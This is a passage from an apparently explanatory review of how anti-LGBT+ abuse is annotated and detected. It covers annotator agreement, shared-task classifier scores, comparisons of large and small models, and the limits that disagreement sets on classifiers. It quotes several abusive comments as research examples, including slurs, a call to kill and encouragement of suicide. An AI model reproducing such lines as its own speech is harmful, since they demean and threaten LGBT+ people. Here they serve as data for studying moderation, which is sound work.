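*Hope vs. Hate* comes closer to answering that question. A Republican, a Democrat and an independent labelled each comment by its attitude to LGBT+ people. Of the 375 annotators, 98 said they were LGBT+. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was:

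| Pair of groups | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.477 |
| LGBT+ annotators and others | 0.449 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.396 |

The researchers conclude that politics divided annotators more than being LGBT+ did. The differences are in that direction, but they are small. No two Republicans labelled the same comment, so it is impossible to tell whether Republicans agree with each other more than with Democrats. LGBT+ annotators may also have been more likely to be Democrats, in which case the two comparisons partly measure the same thing.

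One comment in the dataset thanked somebody for a story that "highlights how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Republican annotator labelled it negative, and the other two labelled it positive. "Treatment" could mean how society treats trans people or the medical care they receive, and an annotator's politics may affect which meaning comes to mind first. Some annotators also gave homophobic responses when the survey invited feedback. Researchers who recruit from the general public should expect a few annotators to dislike LGBT+ people.

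### How the choice of annotators changes the gold label

In a hypothetical example, LGBT+ annotators call the post "Gay men shouldn't work in nurseries" abusive 80% of the time, and other annotators do so 30% of the time. Five annotators label it independently, and the majority decides.

| LGBT+ annotators out of five | Chance that the gold label is "abusive" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 49% |
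| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 94% |

With one LGBT+ annotator on a panel of five, the post can get a majority for "abusive" in two ways. Either that annotator and at least two of the other four call it abusive, which happens 28% of the time, or at least three of the other four do so without that annotator's support, which happens 2% of the time. Including one LGBT+ annotator on an otherwise heterosexual and cisgender panel therefore usually leaves the label unchanged. With three LGBT+ annotators, the likely label changes from "not abusive" to "abusive", although the post and the instructions are the same.

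Goyal and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.5% of Americans are LGBT+. At that rate, 79% of randomly chosen panels of five annotators would have no LGBT+ member.

Goyal and colleagues' averages suggest that a gap as wide as 50 percentage points is unusual, though individual comments can have one. The gap can also be reversed. If outsiders are more likely to object to a friendly use of a slur, a panel of mostly outsiders will tend to label it abusive.

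### Six people and one slur

Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating the targeted group's labels as the gold standard, but a later study casts doubt on whether such a standard exists. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked LGBT+ people to label 100 posts containing "fag" or a variant of it. Other annotators labeled 100 posts with the n-word and 100 with "bitch". The posts came from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets.

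The table shows the results for the LGBT+ annotators. The percentages are shares of all the answers they gave.

| Question | Most common answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | Yes 57%, no 43% | 0.27 |
| Should a program report the post as hate speech if its author is from the out-group? | Yes 56%, no 44% | 0.24 |
| Should it report the post if the author is from the in-group? | Yes 29%, no 71% | 0.17 |
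| Whom is the slur aimed at? | People from a community associated with it 44% | 0.16 |
| In what context does it appear, such as a quotation or sarcasm? | Discussion of identity 27% | 0.13 |
| If the author is from the in-group, what kind of reclamation is it? | Neither kind 51%, insular 41%, pride 9% | 0.07 |

These alphas are very low. The alpha of 0.27 for derogatory use implies that two annotators gave the same answer about 64% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. For the other two slurs, the highest alpha on any question was 0.33.

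The annotators mostly disagreed about whether a use was reclaimed at all, and some couldn't imagine how anybody could have meant certain posts in a reclaimed way. They were also supposed to use Jeshion's distinction between pride and insular reclamation, but merging the two kinds raised alpha only from 0.07 to about 0.10.

Like the trans and non-binary annotators of QueerReclaimLex, these annotators were far more tolerant of in-group authors, but they disagreed about which posts were acceptable from them. When one annotator wanted a post reported even if its author was in the group, a second would have agreed only about 41% of the time.

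### What the interviews add

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven annotators, three of whom had labelled the posts containing the slur for gay men. Their answers suggest some reasons for the disagreement.

One participant, who is trans, didn't reclaim the word and thought it belonged more to cisgender gay men. This person felt like an outsider to the slur, although they count as an insider in the study. Another had grown up with slurs in a different language and found the English one more "chic". This person thought almost any word could do harm if the speaker meant it to.

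A third interviewee doubted that moderators could find a rule that suited everybody, because people respond to the word differently. Removing a post might protect one reader but harm others who use the word among themselves. The interviewee also distrusted automated moderation after losing a Facebook Marketplace account, apparently because the profile contained the word "trans".

A shared identity doesn't remove differences between annotators, and longer instructions might not either. Two annotators may understand a post in the same way but want different things done about it, because one associates a word in it with being bullied and the other associates it with friends.

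### The comparison with Perspective

Chance and colleagues also measured how far Perspective's score for attacks on identity was from the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. For the slur for gay men, the average gap was 0.31 when the author was from the in-group and 0.30 when not. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for outsiders, so Perspective's scores were much closer to what Black annotators wanted when the author was an outsider.

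Some of the gap is unavoidable with so few annotators. If exactly half of all LGBT+ people wanted a post reported, the share among six of them would differ from one half by 0.16 on average. The comparison also assumes that a score for attacks on identity should match the share of people who want a post reported, even though the two measure different things.

Perspective gave "Smoking 20 fags at once is insanity" a score of at least 0.70, although "fags" here is the British word for cigarettes. It gave "Shut up Fag bag" at most 0.10, although nearly all the annotators wanted the post reported if its author was an outsider. The annotators plainly had knowledge that Perspective's scores didn't reflect, but understanding the cigarette example only requires some familiarity with British English, not experience of being LGBT+.

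### How much weight can the study bear?

Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through networks for AI researchers, including Queer in AI, and say their results don't generalise. Some annotators spoke English as a second language. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of annotators. One passage has six people labelling the slur for gay men and nine labelling "bitch", and another has the reverse. The published label counts for the slur for gay men are consistent with six annotators, since they show 600 answers to each question about 100 posts.

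The design probably lowered agreement too. The annotators received written definitions but no training, and the instructions asked them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community. This is a reasonable way to study how opinions vary, but it doesn't show how closely the same people could agree after practising with shared rules. HODI's three LGBT+ annotators, who answered a simpler question about more varied tweets, reached a kappa of 0.58.

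More importantly, no non-LGBT+ annotators labelled the same posts, so the study can't show that LGBT+ people disagree with each other more than other people do. The posts may just be hard to label. MultiPRIDE's mixed panel had an alpha of 0.16 for English posts, most of which contain the same slur. In the Mexican data, which allow a more direct comparison, heterosexual annotators agreed with each other about gayphobia more often than LGBT+ annotators did. Their higher agreement doesn't mean they were more accurate, since they may have relied on the same few obvious signs.

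LGBT+ annotators can differ both from other people and from each other. In the nursery example, an LGBT+ annotator and an outsider would give different answers 62% of the time. Two LGBT+ annotators would differ 32% of the time, even though both are much more likely than an outsider to call the post abusive.

LGBT+ annotators are worth including because they are more likely to know the slang and can say how a post affects the people it is about. But a label from three of them shouldn't be treated as the whole community's view, especially on slurs. It also matters which LGBT+ people take part. For a slur against trans women, trans women's answers are more informative than a general LGBT+ panel's, though trans women may still disagree with each other. Some researchers have therefore built models that predict each annotator's answers separately.

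### The burden on LGBT+ annotators

Relying on LGBT+ annotators means a small group of people has to read a lot of abuse about themselves. Suppose a company wants three LGBT+ annotators and two others to label each of 10,000 abusive posts. If 45 of its 1,000 annotators are LGBT+, each of them has to read about 667 posts, while each of the other annotators reads about 21.

In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where four LGBT+ people with technical backgrounds discussed this kind of work. They worried that reading even minor abuse every day could eventually cause anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. Confidentiality agreements can stop annotators from talking about what they have read. In a hostile country, they may also be unable to explain why it upsets them without revealing that they are LGBT+. Where homosexuality is a crime, complaining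 to an employer or going to court could expose them to prosecution. The participants also cited reporting that some annotators in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour.

These are the concerns of four people after a half-hour exercise, so they don't show how common such harm is. They are plausible, though, and many Tamil speakers have already refused to label comments for the seven-category scheme for fear that others might think they were LGBT+.

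Researchers have tried to reduce the burden. *Hope vs. Hate* limited each batch to 30 comments, which took about 12 minutes. Chance and colleagues gave people two weeks to label 100 posts, encouraged them to take breaks and let them withdraw at any time. Of the 54 people who completed the initial survey, 21 finished the task, but the paper doesn't report how many left because of the content.

Goyal and colleagues offered their annotators a chatroom for support and limited how much abuse they saw. They used Perspective to choose the comments, so that no more than 30% had a toxicity score above 0.6. An outside company recruited the annotators and kept their identities from the researchers. Limiting the abuse protects annotators but leaves fewer abusive comments to study. The LGBT+ and control groups differed most in their odds of labelling a comment as a threat, and a sample chosen to be mild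 will contain few threats.

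## How well do classifiers recognise each category?

A shortage of abusive comments also hurts classifiers' performance and makes their scores easy to misread. On the English data from Chakravarthi and colleagues, a program that labels every comment as non-abusive is 94% accurate.

Macro F1 shows how little this means. In the three-class version, the program labels every comment "non-anti-LGBT+". For that category it has a precision of 4,657/4,946, or 0.942, and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.970. It never finds a homophobic or transphobic comment, so its F1 for each of those categories is 0:

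macro F1 = (0.970 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.32

A classifier that scores 0.32 on these comments may therefore have learned nothing. The best one that Chakravarthi and colleagues trained for their 2021 paper scored 0.46. Its accuracy was 91%, lower than the program that labels every comment harmless, because it labelled some harmless comments as abusive. Its other scores imply an F1 of about 0.95 for harmless comments and an average of about 0.21 for homophobic and transphobic ones.

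### The first classifiers, in 2021

Chakravarthi and colleagues tried 22 configurations, pairing each of five standard algorithms with four ways of turning text into numbers and adding two neural networks. On the English three-class data, three configurations got the same scores as the program that finds no abuse. A multilingual version of BERT did even worse, with an accuracy of 6% and a macro F1 of 0.04, the scores a program would get by calling every comment homophobic.

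Two of the four text representations used sequences of three words, formed after the researchers removed very common words. If they applied this literally, "This is actually Disease" would shrink to "actually disease", which contains no three-word sequence, so the classifier would have no input. The other two represented words by numbers learned from large collections of text, and they produced the best result in every setting below.

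| Macro F1 | Three classes | Five classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: finds no abuse | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| English: best classifier | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Tamil: finds no abuse | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Tamil: best classifier | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Tamil-English: finds no abuse | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Tamil-English: best classifier | 0.52 | 0.42 | – |

In the "finds no abuse" rows, the program always chooses the most common category. The last cell is empty because the published seven-class scores for Tamil-English repeat the five-class ones almost row for row, probably through a copying error.

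The English scores fall as the number of categories rises, but so does the score from labelling everything as non-abusive. The best classifier beats that baseline by 0.14 with three categories, 0.20 with five and 0.18 with seven. The lower scores therefore reflect the larger number of categories to get wrong, and don't show that the classifier was worse at the finer task.

By contrast, the best Tamil classifier, which combines the votes of many decision trees, saw its score fall by only 0.02 when the researchers divided abuse into derogation and threats. This suggests that it could tell the two apart reasonably well, although the Tamil data contain only 125 threats. In the seven-class test its macro precision was 0.94 and its macro recall 0.70, so it missed far more than it wrongly flagged. Tamil has over three times as many abusive comments as English, which must help. Repeated comments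 may also raise its scores, since the researchers don't mention removing duplicates.

### Has English improved since then?

LT-EDI, a workshop on language technology for equality, diversity and inclusion, ran a competition using the dataset. *Overview of The Shared Task on Homophobia and Transphobia Detection* (Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues, 2022) reports 13 entries for English. The winning team fine-tuned RoBERTa, giving this general language model further training on the labelled comments. Its entry had the highest macro F1, at 0.57, but the lowest accuracy of all 13, at 91%.

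Two later overviews list training, development and test comments that add up to exactly the same totals for each English category. They are Chakravarthi, Kumaresan and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of Third Shared Task on Homophobia and Transphobia Detection*, and Kumaresan, Chakravarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Fourth Shared Task on Homophobia and Transphobia Span Detection*. The English scores therefore seem to cover one set of comments over four years:

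| Year | Best macro F1 | Average F1 for homophobia and transphobia (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 2022 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 2024 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 2025 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The estimates assume that the winners had an F1 of 0.95 to 0.97 for harmless comments, as nearly any program would.

The English test set for 2024 and 2025 has 990 comments, of which 55 are homophobic and only 4 are transphobic, so its scores don't show that classifiers have got worse since 2022. A classifier that finds one of the 4 transphobic comments, with no false alarms, has an F1 of 0.40 for transphobia. Finding a second raises that to 0.67 and increases the macro F1 by 0.089. The first and sixth teams in 2024 were also 0.089 apart, so a single comment could account for the whole gap.

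Some entries didn't work. Two of the eleven English teams in 2024 scored 0.323, the same as a program that labels every text as non-abusive. The overview also describes one team's 94% in English as "high accuracy", but that program would achieve the same figure.

Thirty participants registered for the 2025 edition, but only two teams submitted results. One used a vote among decision trees, and the other combined several older kinds of neural network, so the low scores that year are weak evidence of what the best available methods could do. Nobody entered a second task, which asked for the exact words that made a comment homophobic or transphobic, in English, Tamil and Marathi.

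### From 0.33 in Hindi to 0.97 in Telugu

The competition has gradually added other languages, and the results vary widely. The table gives the share of abusive comments in each test set, the macro F1 of a program that labels every comment non-abusive, and the best scores from the last two editions.

| Language | Abusive comments | Finds no abuse | Best in 2024 | Best in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
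| Telugu | 62% | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Gujarati | 54% | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Kannada | 56% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Malayalam | 22% | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Tamil | 24% | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Tulu (two classes) | 18% | 0.45 | 0.71 | – |
| Marathi | 24% | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 50% | 0.22 | 0.58 | – |
| English | 6% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Hindi | 4% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

These overviews don't publish scores for each category, but the high averages limit how low any category's score can be. Telugu's average of 0.971 means its three F1 scores add up to 2.913, so even if two were perfect, the third would be 0.91. By the same reasoning, no category in Malayalam can have scored below 0.82, including transphobia, which has just 52 test comments.

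The balance between categories clearly affects how well classifiers perform. In 2024 one team used the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, for nine of the ten languages. The team came joint first in Telugu with a score of 0.97, but its scores in English and Hindi were identical to those of a program that finds no abuse. When 94% of the training comments are harmless, a program can classify most of them correctly by labelling every comment harmless.

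Balance doesn't fully explain the scores, though. Half of the Spanish test comments are abusive, yet the best score was only 0.58. The Spanish training data also contain more transphobic comments than the Malayalam data (250 against 170). Abuse in Malayalam may use a few distinctive words that are easy to learn, but the overview has no examples to check this against. Only four teams entered for Spanish, compared with nine for Malayalam, so perhaps nobody tried a better method.

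The choice of model can make a large difference. In Malayalam, the winning team in 2024 fine-tuned MuRIL, a language model built for Indian languages, and scored 0.94. The team that used XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.51, and the best entry in 2025 scored 0.40 on what appears to be the same test.

Other attempts to help the models had mixed results:

- **Showing rare comments more often.** Several teams repeated abusive comments during training or generated artificial ones, so that the program couldn't ignore them. One such team came first in Hindi and Kannada in 2024 and second in English, while another came last in Tamil. Repeating seven transphobic comments (all that the English training data contain) doesn't tell a program what an eighth might look like.
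- **More social media text.** *cantnlp@LT-EDI-2023* (2023) describes a team that gave XLM-RoBERTa extra practice on social media posts from relevant places and times. It built the best seven-category system for Malayalam that year. In 2024 the same team found no significant benefit from additional social media data.
- **Text that is itself abusive.** One team in 2022 found that HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive language, did better than ordinary BERT on the English comments. A later test on general hate speech, described below, found it slightly worse.

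### Which categories do classifiers confuse?

The best public evidence on individual classifier errors in this dataset is still the 2021 paper by Chakravarthi and colleagues, which lists 27 comments that their best classifiers got wrong. They picked three for each combination of language and number of classes, so the list shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

| Kind of error | Comments |
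|---|---|
| Mixed up two harmless categories | 11 |
| Treated abuse as harmless | 9 |
| Treated a harmless comment as abuse | 5 |
| Confused homophobia with transphobia | 2 |

Most of the 11 errors between harmless categories wouldn't matter to a moderator. For example, one classifier labelled "I like your videos. They are great." as hope speech when the gold label was "none of the above".

The nine missed comments, all in Tamil or Tamil-English, are much more serious. One tells someone to commit suicide, and another recommends beating trans people with a boot. The classifier put both in "none of the above", the same category as thanks for a good video. In a third, the writer says that "we should kill them all". The paper gives the classifier's answer for this comment as counter-speech, but the comment comes from a three-class test with no such category. The answer was presumably "non-anti-LGBT+".

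A classifier wrongly labelled "Lesbian sex is important in our society" as transphobic. The researchers attribute errors like this to the mere mention of lesbian or gay people. That can't explain why a Tamil comment about somebody asking for 1,500 rupees a day was also wrongly labelled transphobic.

Both confusions between homophobia and transphobia involve comments that don't name a group. The full published translation of one is "What the shit is that?" The annotators labelled it homophobic, presumably from the surrounding comments, and the classifier labelled it transphobic. Without those comments, neither a program nor a person could do much better.

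### Large language models against small trained ones

Most of the competition entries are small models by current standards. On detailed categories, small trained models can still considerably outperform large language models that work from written instructions.

In *When Words Wear Masks*, Singhal and Joshi (2026) compared the two approaches on 3,296 hateful tweets about various groups. Each tweet could have more than one of seven labels for the writer's intent, such as mockery or intimidation, and more than one of eight labels for its likely impact, such as psychological harm or incitement to violence. They fine-tuned 19 small models on 1,978 of the tweets and tested them on 659 others. They gave the four large models the full definitions, either alone or with three examples.

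| Model | Intent, macro F1 | Impact, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model for each task | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The table shows each large model's better result on each task. Examples didn't reliably help. They lowered GPT-5's score for impact from 0.52 to 0.49.

The large models went wrong mainly by choosing too many labels. Classifying a tweet's intent took seven yes-or-no decisions. GPT-5 got about two of these wrong per tweet, whereas a fine-tuned RoBERTa made about one error for every four tweets. RoBERTa got the exact set of intent labels right for 81% of tweets, and no large model did so for more than 8%.

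The gap between the small and large models may not reflect how well they understand the categories. Many hateful tweets could plausibly do psychological harm, spread prejudice and disrupt public discussion at once, so a model that follows the definitions literally will assign several categories. The small models saw nearly 2,000 examples of how three annotators applied the definitions, and could learn when those annotators left a category out. Singhal and Joshi showed the large models' labels to the same annotators, who often rejected them. But the annotators were in effect comparing the labels with their own earlier decisions.

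The comparison also seems uneven. The large models' published error rates all correspond to whole numbers of mistakes on 100 tweets, which suggests that Singhal and Joshi tested them on only 100 of the 659 tweets. The scores imply those 100 tweets had at least 147 intent labels, whereas 100 average test tweets would have about 112. Harder tweets could explain part of the gap in scores, but probably not most of it.

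All four large models date from 2025, and newer ones are better. But GPT-6 Sol still made many errors on the posts from Twitter and Gab, and teams using large models won only the English task in the competition on reclaimed slurs. It seems reasonable to fine-tune a small model when a platform has thousands of consistent labels, and to use a large model when it has few labels or expects to change its rules.

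### Does a better definition help?

A platform can easily change the rules for a large model by rewriting its instructions, but the model may not respond as intended. Melis and colleagues tested this by breaking 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements and recombining them. A basic definition is malevolent content towards a group or person because of characteristics the group shares. They could then add a list of characteristics that includes sexual orientation, a reminder that hate can be implicit, or an exception for attacks on ideas and opinions.

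Three fairly small language models classified 3,901 texts from each of three datasets using these definitions, the dataset's own definition, or no definition. The wording affected the results, but no definition was best for every model and dataset. More detail sometimes reduced missed texts and sometimes false alarms. It was most useful for distinctions such as recognising implicit hate.

The models were small and are now old, and the randomness in how they chose their answers could account for small differences. But Paschalides and colleagues found the same inconsistency in much newer models. If a platform wanted to exempt religious opinions about homosexuality by adding a sentence to the instructions, its staff would have to check how the sentence affected real comments, including comments it wasn't meant to affect.

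### Why a good test score can mean many false alarms

In the test sets that Melis and colleagues used, 68% of the texts are hateful, whereas about 6% of the English YouTube comments are abusive. A classifier with the same recall and false positive rate on both would therefore have lower precision on the YouTube comments.

Suppose it catches 90% of abusive texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a test set that is 68% hateful, 95% of its flags are correct. Now give it 10,000 English comments with the same mix as the YouTube data:

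| | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 584 | 9,416 |
| Flagged | 526 | 942 |
| Not flagged | 58 | 8,474 |

The classifier now flags 1,468 comments, and only 36% of the flags are correct. A platform that deleted every flagged comment would remove almost two harmless comments for each abusive one.

Many of those false alarms would be comments from LGBT+ people and their supporters. A quarter of the harmless English comments are counter-speech or hope speech, so if the false alarms were spread evenly, about 237 of the 942 would fall on those two categories. The number could well be higher, because supportive comments are more likely than other harmless comments to contain the words that trigger false alarms. Chakravarthi and colleagues warn that an automated system with this fault would marginalise the people it is meant to protect.

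Although the 58 missed comments are fewer, they may not do less harm. Macro F1 gives the same weight to a missed call for murder as to a missed stereotype if both belong to the same category. They always do in the three-class competitions, which have no separate label for threats. A platform that relies on such a classifier would need another way to find threats, such as user reports.

### When the classifier isn't to blame

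Platforms can also remove harmless posts or leave abuse up when their classifiers work as intended. For example, a classifier that follows Meta's rules perfectly will leave up the claim that gay people are mentally ill, because those rules allow it.

The platform also decides how to act on the classifier's output. Many classifiers produce a score, and the platform chooses how high it must be before a post is removed. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless speech. In the example above, moderators who checked all 1,468 flags could in principle restore the 942 harmless comments, but they might also reject some correct flags or let their own prejudices influence their decisions.

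Users rarely see which of these steps went wrong. When Chance and colleagues' interviewee lost a Facebook Marketplace account, the cause could have been a classifier, a simple keyword filter, a hostile user who reported the profile, or a tired moderator. Removal figures alone can't distinguish between these causes. To tell them apart, a platform would have to record the classifier's output, the rule applied and any human decision for each post, and let outside researchers check a sample, including posts nobody flagged.

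## Does annotator disagreement limit what a classifier can achieve?

Like annotators, outside researchers who checked a sample of a platform's decisions would disagree about some of them. When people disagree, no classifier can match everyone's answer. How much this limits its score depends on why they disagree and whose answer it should give.

### Four sources of disagreement

Disagreement has at least four sources, and each allows a different remedy. The examples are invented.

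| Source | Example | Why annotators differ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | "Congratulations to both brides!" | A tired annotator clicks "homophobic" by mistake | More care, such as breaks and checks |
| Unclear guidelines | "This phone update is so gay." | The guidelines don't say whether an insult to a phone counts | A better definition |
| Missing context | "Keep them away from my kids." | "Them" could be drag queens or the neighbour's dogs | The video or the earlier comments |
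| Differing values | "I love my gay brother, but marriage is for a man and a woman." | Everyone understands the post, but only some find it demeaning | None by labelling, since votes can't settle values |

Annotators' accidental mistakes seem to be the smallest problem. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues had annotators answer narrower questions about each tweet, such as which group it targeted, before deciding whether it was hateful. For 274 of 4,999 tweets (5.5%), the final answer contradicted the earlier ones, and the researchers discarded these tweets. Yet raw agreement was only 72%. Some of the contradictions weren't accidental, since a few annotators kept marking pornography as hateful even after the researchers revised the guidelines to prevent this.

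Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to identify why annotators disagreed about each of 2,574 English tweets. The tweets came from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021), in which five people judged whether each one was offensive. Sandri and colleagues attributed 1,699 disagreements to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity (such as sarcasm), 360 to missing information and 12 to slips. The number of slips is low partly because the original researchers had already removed careless annotators.

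The 1,699 disputes aren't all about values, though. A linguist inferred their causes from the tweets without asking the annotators, and the scheme has no category for unclear guidelines. It counts disputes over swearing as subjective, but guidelines could settle many of these by stating whether a swear word alone makes a tweet offensive. About 40% of the tweets had more than one possible cause of disagreement, so more context might also have resolved some of the "subjective" disputes.

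Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, provide further evidence that slips don't explain the disagreement. They studied HateXplain, a dataset of posts about several groups, including LGBT+ people. Three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. When one chose "hateful" and another "offensive", usually more than half of the words that either had highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The two annotators had evidently noticed the same things in the post, but either different values or a vague line between "hateful" and "offensive" could explain their different labels.

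### The best possible single answer

Suppose five annotators label 100 posts. They are unanimous on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. A program that gives one answer per post does best by always choosing the majority answer, which matches everyone on the unanimous posts and three people in five on the rest:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 3/5 = 0.84

A classifier can match a randomly chosen annotator at most 84% of the time, because the other 16% of the labels come from people who disagree with the majority. More training data wouldn't raise this limit.

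The same calculation can be done for a real dataset, the Italian HODI tweets. Their kappa implies that the three LGBT+ annotators were unanimous on about 69% of the tweets, which puts the limit at about 90%.

Even that is probably too high, because small panels understate disagreement. If 60% of the population would call each post in a set hateful, the true limit for those posts is 60%. But three randomly chosen people will be unanimous 28% of the time, and a researcher who used their answers would estimate a limit of 76%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, addresses this kind of error, which earlier research on disagreement had neglected.

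### How often would a new panel reverse the label?

Small panels also make gold labels unstable. If 60% of a population would call a post hateful, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen people do so is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 0.65

If 60% of people would call a post hateful, the majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators will be "hateful" about 68% of the time. The gold label will be "not hateful" in the remaining third or so of cases. A second panel of the same size would reverse the first panel's label 46% of the time with three people and 43% with five. It would take about 65 people to get the population's majority answer 95% of the time, and two people in five would still disagree with that answer.

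Disagreement also limits test scores. Suppose everyone agrees on 60% of the test posts and the population splits 60 to 40 on the rest. A program that always gave the population's majority answer would score only about 87% against gold labels set by majority vote in panels of five. A program that scored clearly higher would probably have learned the habits of the particular annotators who labelled the data. Unstable labels may partly explain why the best MultiPRIDE scores were highest in Italian, where annotators agreed most, and lowest in English, where they agreed least.

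### Scoring classifiers against individual judgments

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how well classifiers' decisions match individual people's views. To avoid counting slips as views, they tried to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they labelled the same comment repeatedly.

Their main dataset has 1.8 million online comments, each labelled toxic or not toxic by 4 to 10 people. It includes 100,696 repeat labels, where an annotator judged the same comment again. The method has four steps:

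1. Group comments by how divided the annotators were, and measure how often people contradicted themselves in each group. Where between 55% and 60% of labels were "toxic", they did so 29.1% of the time.
2. Estimate *p*, the chance that a label differs from the annotator's usual answer. People contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is unusual, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A rate of 29.1% gives a *p* of 17.6%.
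3. Correct the split for these unusual answers. If six annotators in ten called a comment toxic, the formula implies that about 65% of people usually would.
4. Draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected split, and score the classifier against all of them.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a hypothetical program that always gives the majority answer and to a real classifier based on a popular competition entry. AUC measures how well a program ranks toxic comments above harmless ones.

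| Program | Scored against | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | Gold labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always gives the majority answer | Individual judgments | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Real classifier | Gold labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Real classifier | Individual judgments | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The recall of 0.49 means that about half of all "toxic" judgments came from annotators whom the majority outvoted. A classifier that perfectly predicted the gold labels would still miss those judgments.

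Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary program's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of AUC or recall. The imaginary program answers only yes or no, so a program that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUC. The real classifier already has slightly higher recall because it flags more comments. A classifier could therefore exceed an AUC of 0.73, but the fall from 0.97 shows how much disagreement the usual test leaves out.

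The exact figures are uncertain. A different way of estimating *p*, which doesn't need repeat labels, raises the imaginary program's AUC to 0.81. When Gordon and colleagues checked their correction on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, it moved the accuracy score only about a quarter of the way towards the score based on those annotators' most common answers. Still, tasks with less room for opinion gave very different results. The majority answer matched 99.7% of individual judgments about which meaning of a word a sentence used, and 91% of judgments about what a picture showed.

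### What happens when researchers discard disputed posts

Some researchers, including Chakravarthi and colleagues, leave posts out of their datasets when annotators can't agree on a label. As a result, classifiers score higher in testing than they would in use.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained a version of BERT on HateXplain's majority labels. It correctly classified 80% of unanimously labelled posts and 58% of disputed ones. About half the test posts were disputed, so its overall accuracy was 69%. Testing only on the unanimous posts would have raised the reported accuracy to 80%, but a platform using the same model on a similar mix of posts would still get 69%.

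Leonardelli and colleagues found the same pattern with five annotators per tweet. They also relabelled 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition on offensive language, and recalculated the scores of 81 entries.

| How the five annotators voted | F1 of Leonardelli and colleagues' classifier | Average F1 of OffensEval entries |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Four to one | 0.77 | 0.82 |
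| Three to two | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Most OffensEval entries scored above 0.90 overall. Leonardelli and colleagues think this is largely because only 10% of the competition's tweets split annotators three to two. But they estimate the share at just 12% among the 400,000 tweets they collected themselves, so the competition's tweets weren't unusually easy in that respect.

The difference is clearer among offensive tweets. Annotators were unanimous about 45% of those in the competition sample, compared with an estimated 30% in the larger collection. In that collection, about 39% of offensive tweets would split annotators three to two, compared with 9% of inoffensive ones. Discarding tweets with close votes therefore removes a much larger share of the offensive tweets than of the inoffensive ones.

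Discarding disputed posts from the training data is easier to defend. Leonardelli and colleagues' classifier did slightly better without the tweets on which annotators split three to two, with an F1 of 0.755 instead of 0.745. The labels on these tweets still carried some information. A classifier trained only on those tweets reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.51 when random labels replaced the real ones.

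A platform can't easily set aside posts that annotators would disagree about, because it would first have to identify them. Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT to predict which tweets would divide annotators, and it performed poorly.

### Can a program agree with people more than they agree with each other?

A program can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Researchers often claim that this rate is the upper limit. In the earlier example with 100 posts, two of the five annotators chosen at random always agree on the 60 unanimous posts and agree 40% of the time on the rest, so their overall agreement is 76%. A program that always gives the majority answer matches a random annotator 84% of the time.

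Richie and colleagues tested whether disagreement limits a classifier by simulating two annotators whose answers were partly random. They trained the classifier on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.67 between the classifier and the annotators, but only 0.58 between the two annotators. The classifier could always predict the more likely label, without the randomness in the annotators' answers. It also did well when one annotator was stricter than the other, because it learned a compromise between them.

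The program can lose this advantage if the annotators have information that it lacks. In some simulations where the annotators used a second piece of information, they agreed with each other more than the program agreed with them. The same could happen if annotators see the video above the comment "Keep them away from my kids" and the classifier is given only the comment.

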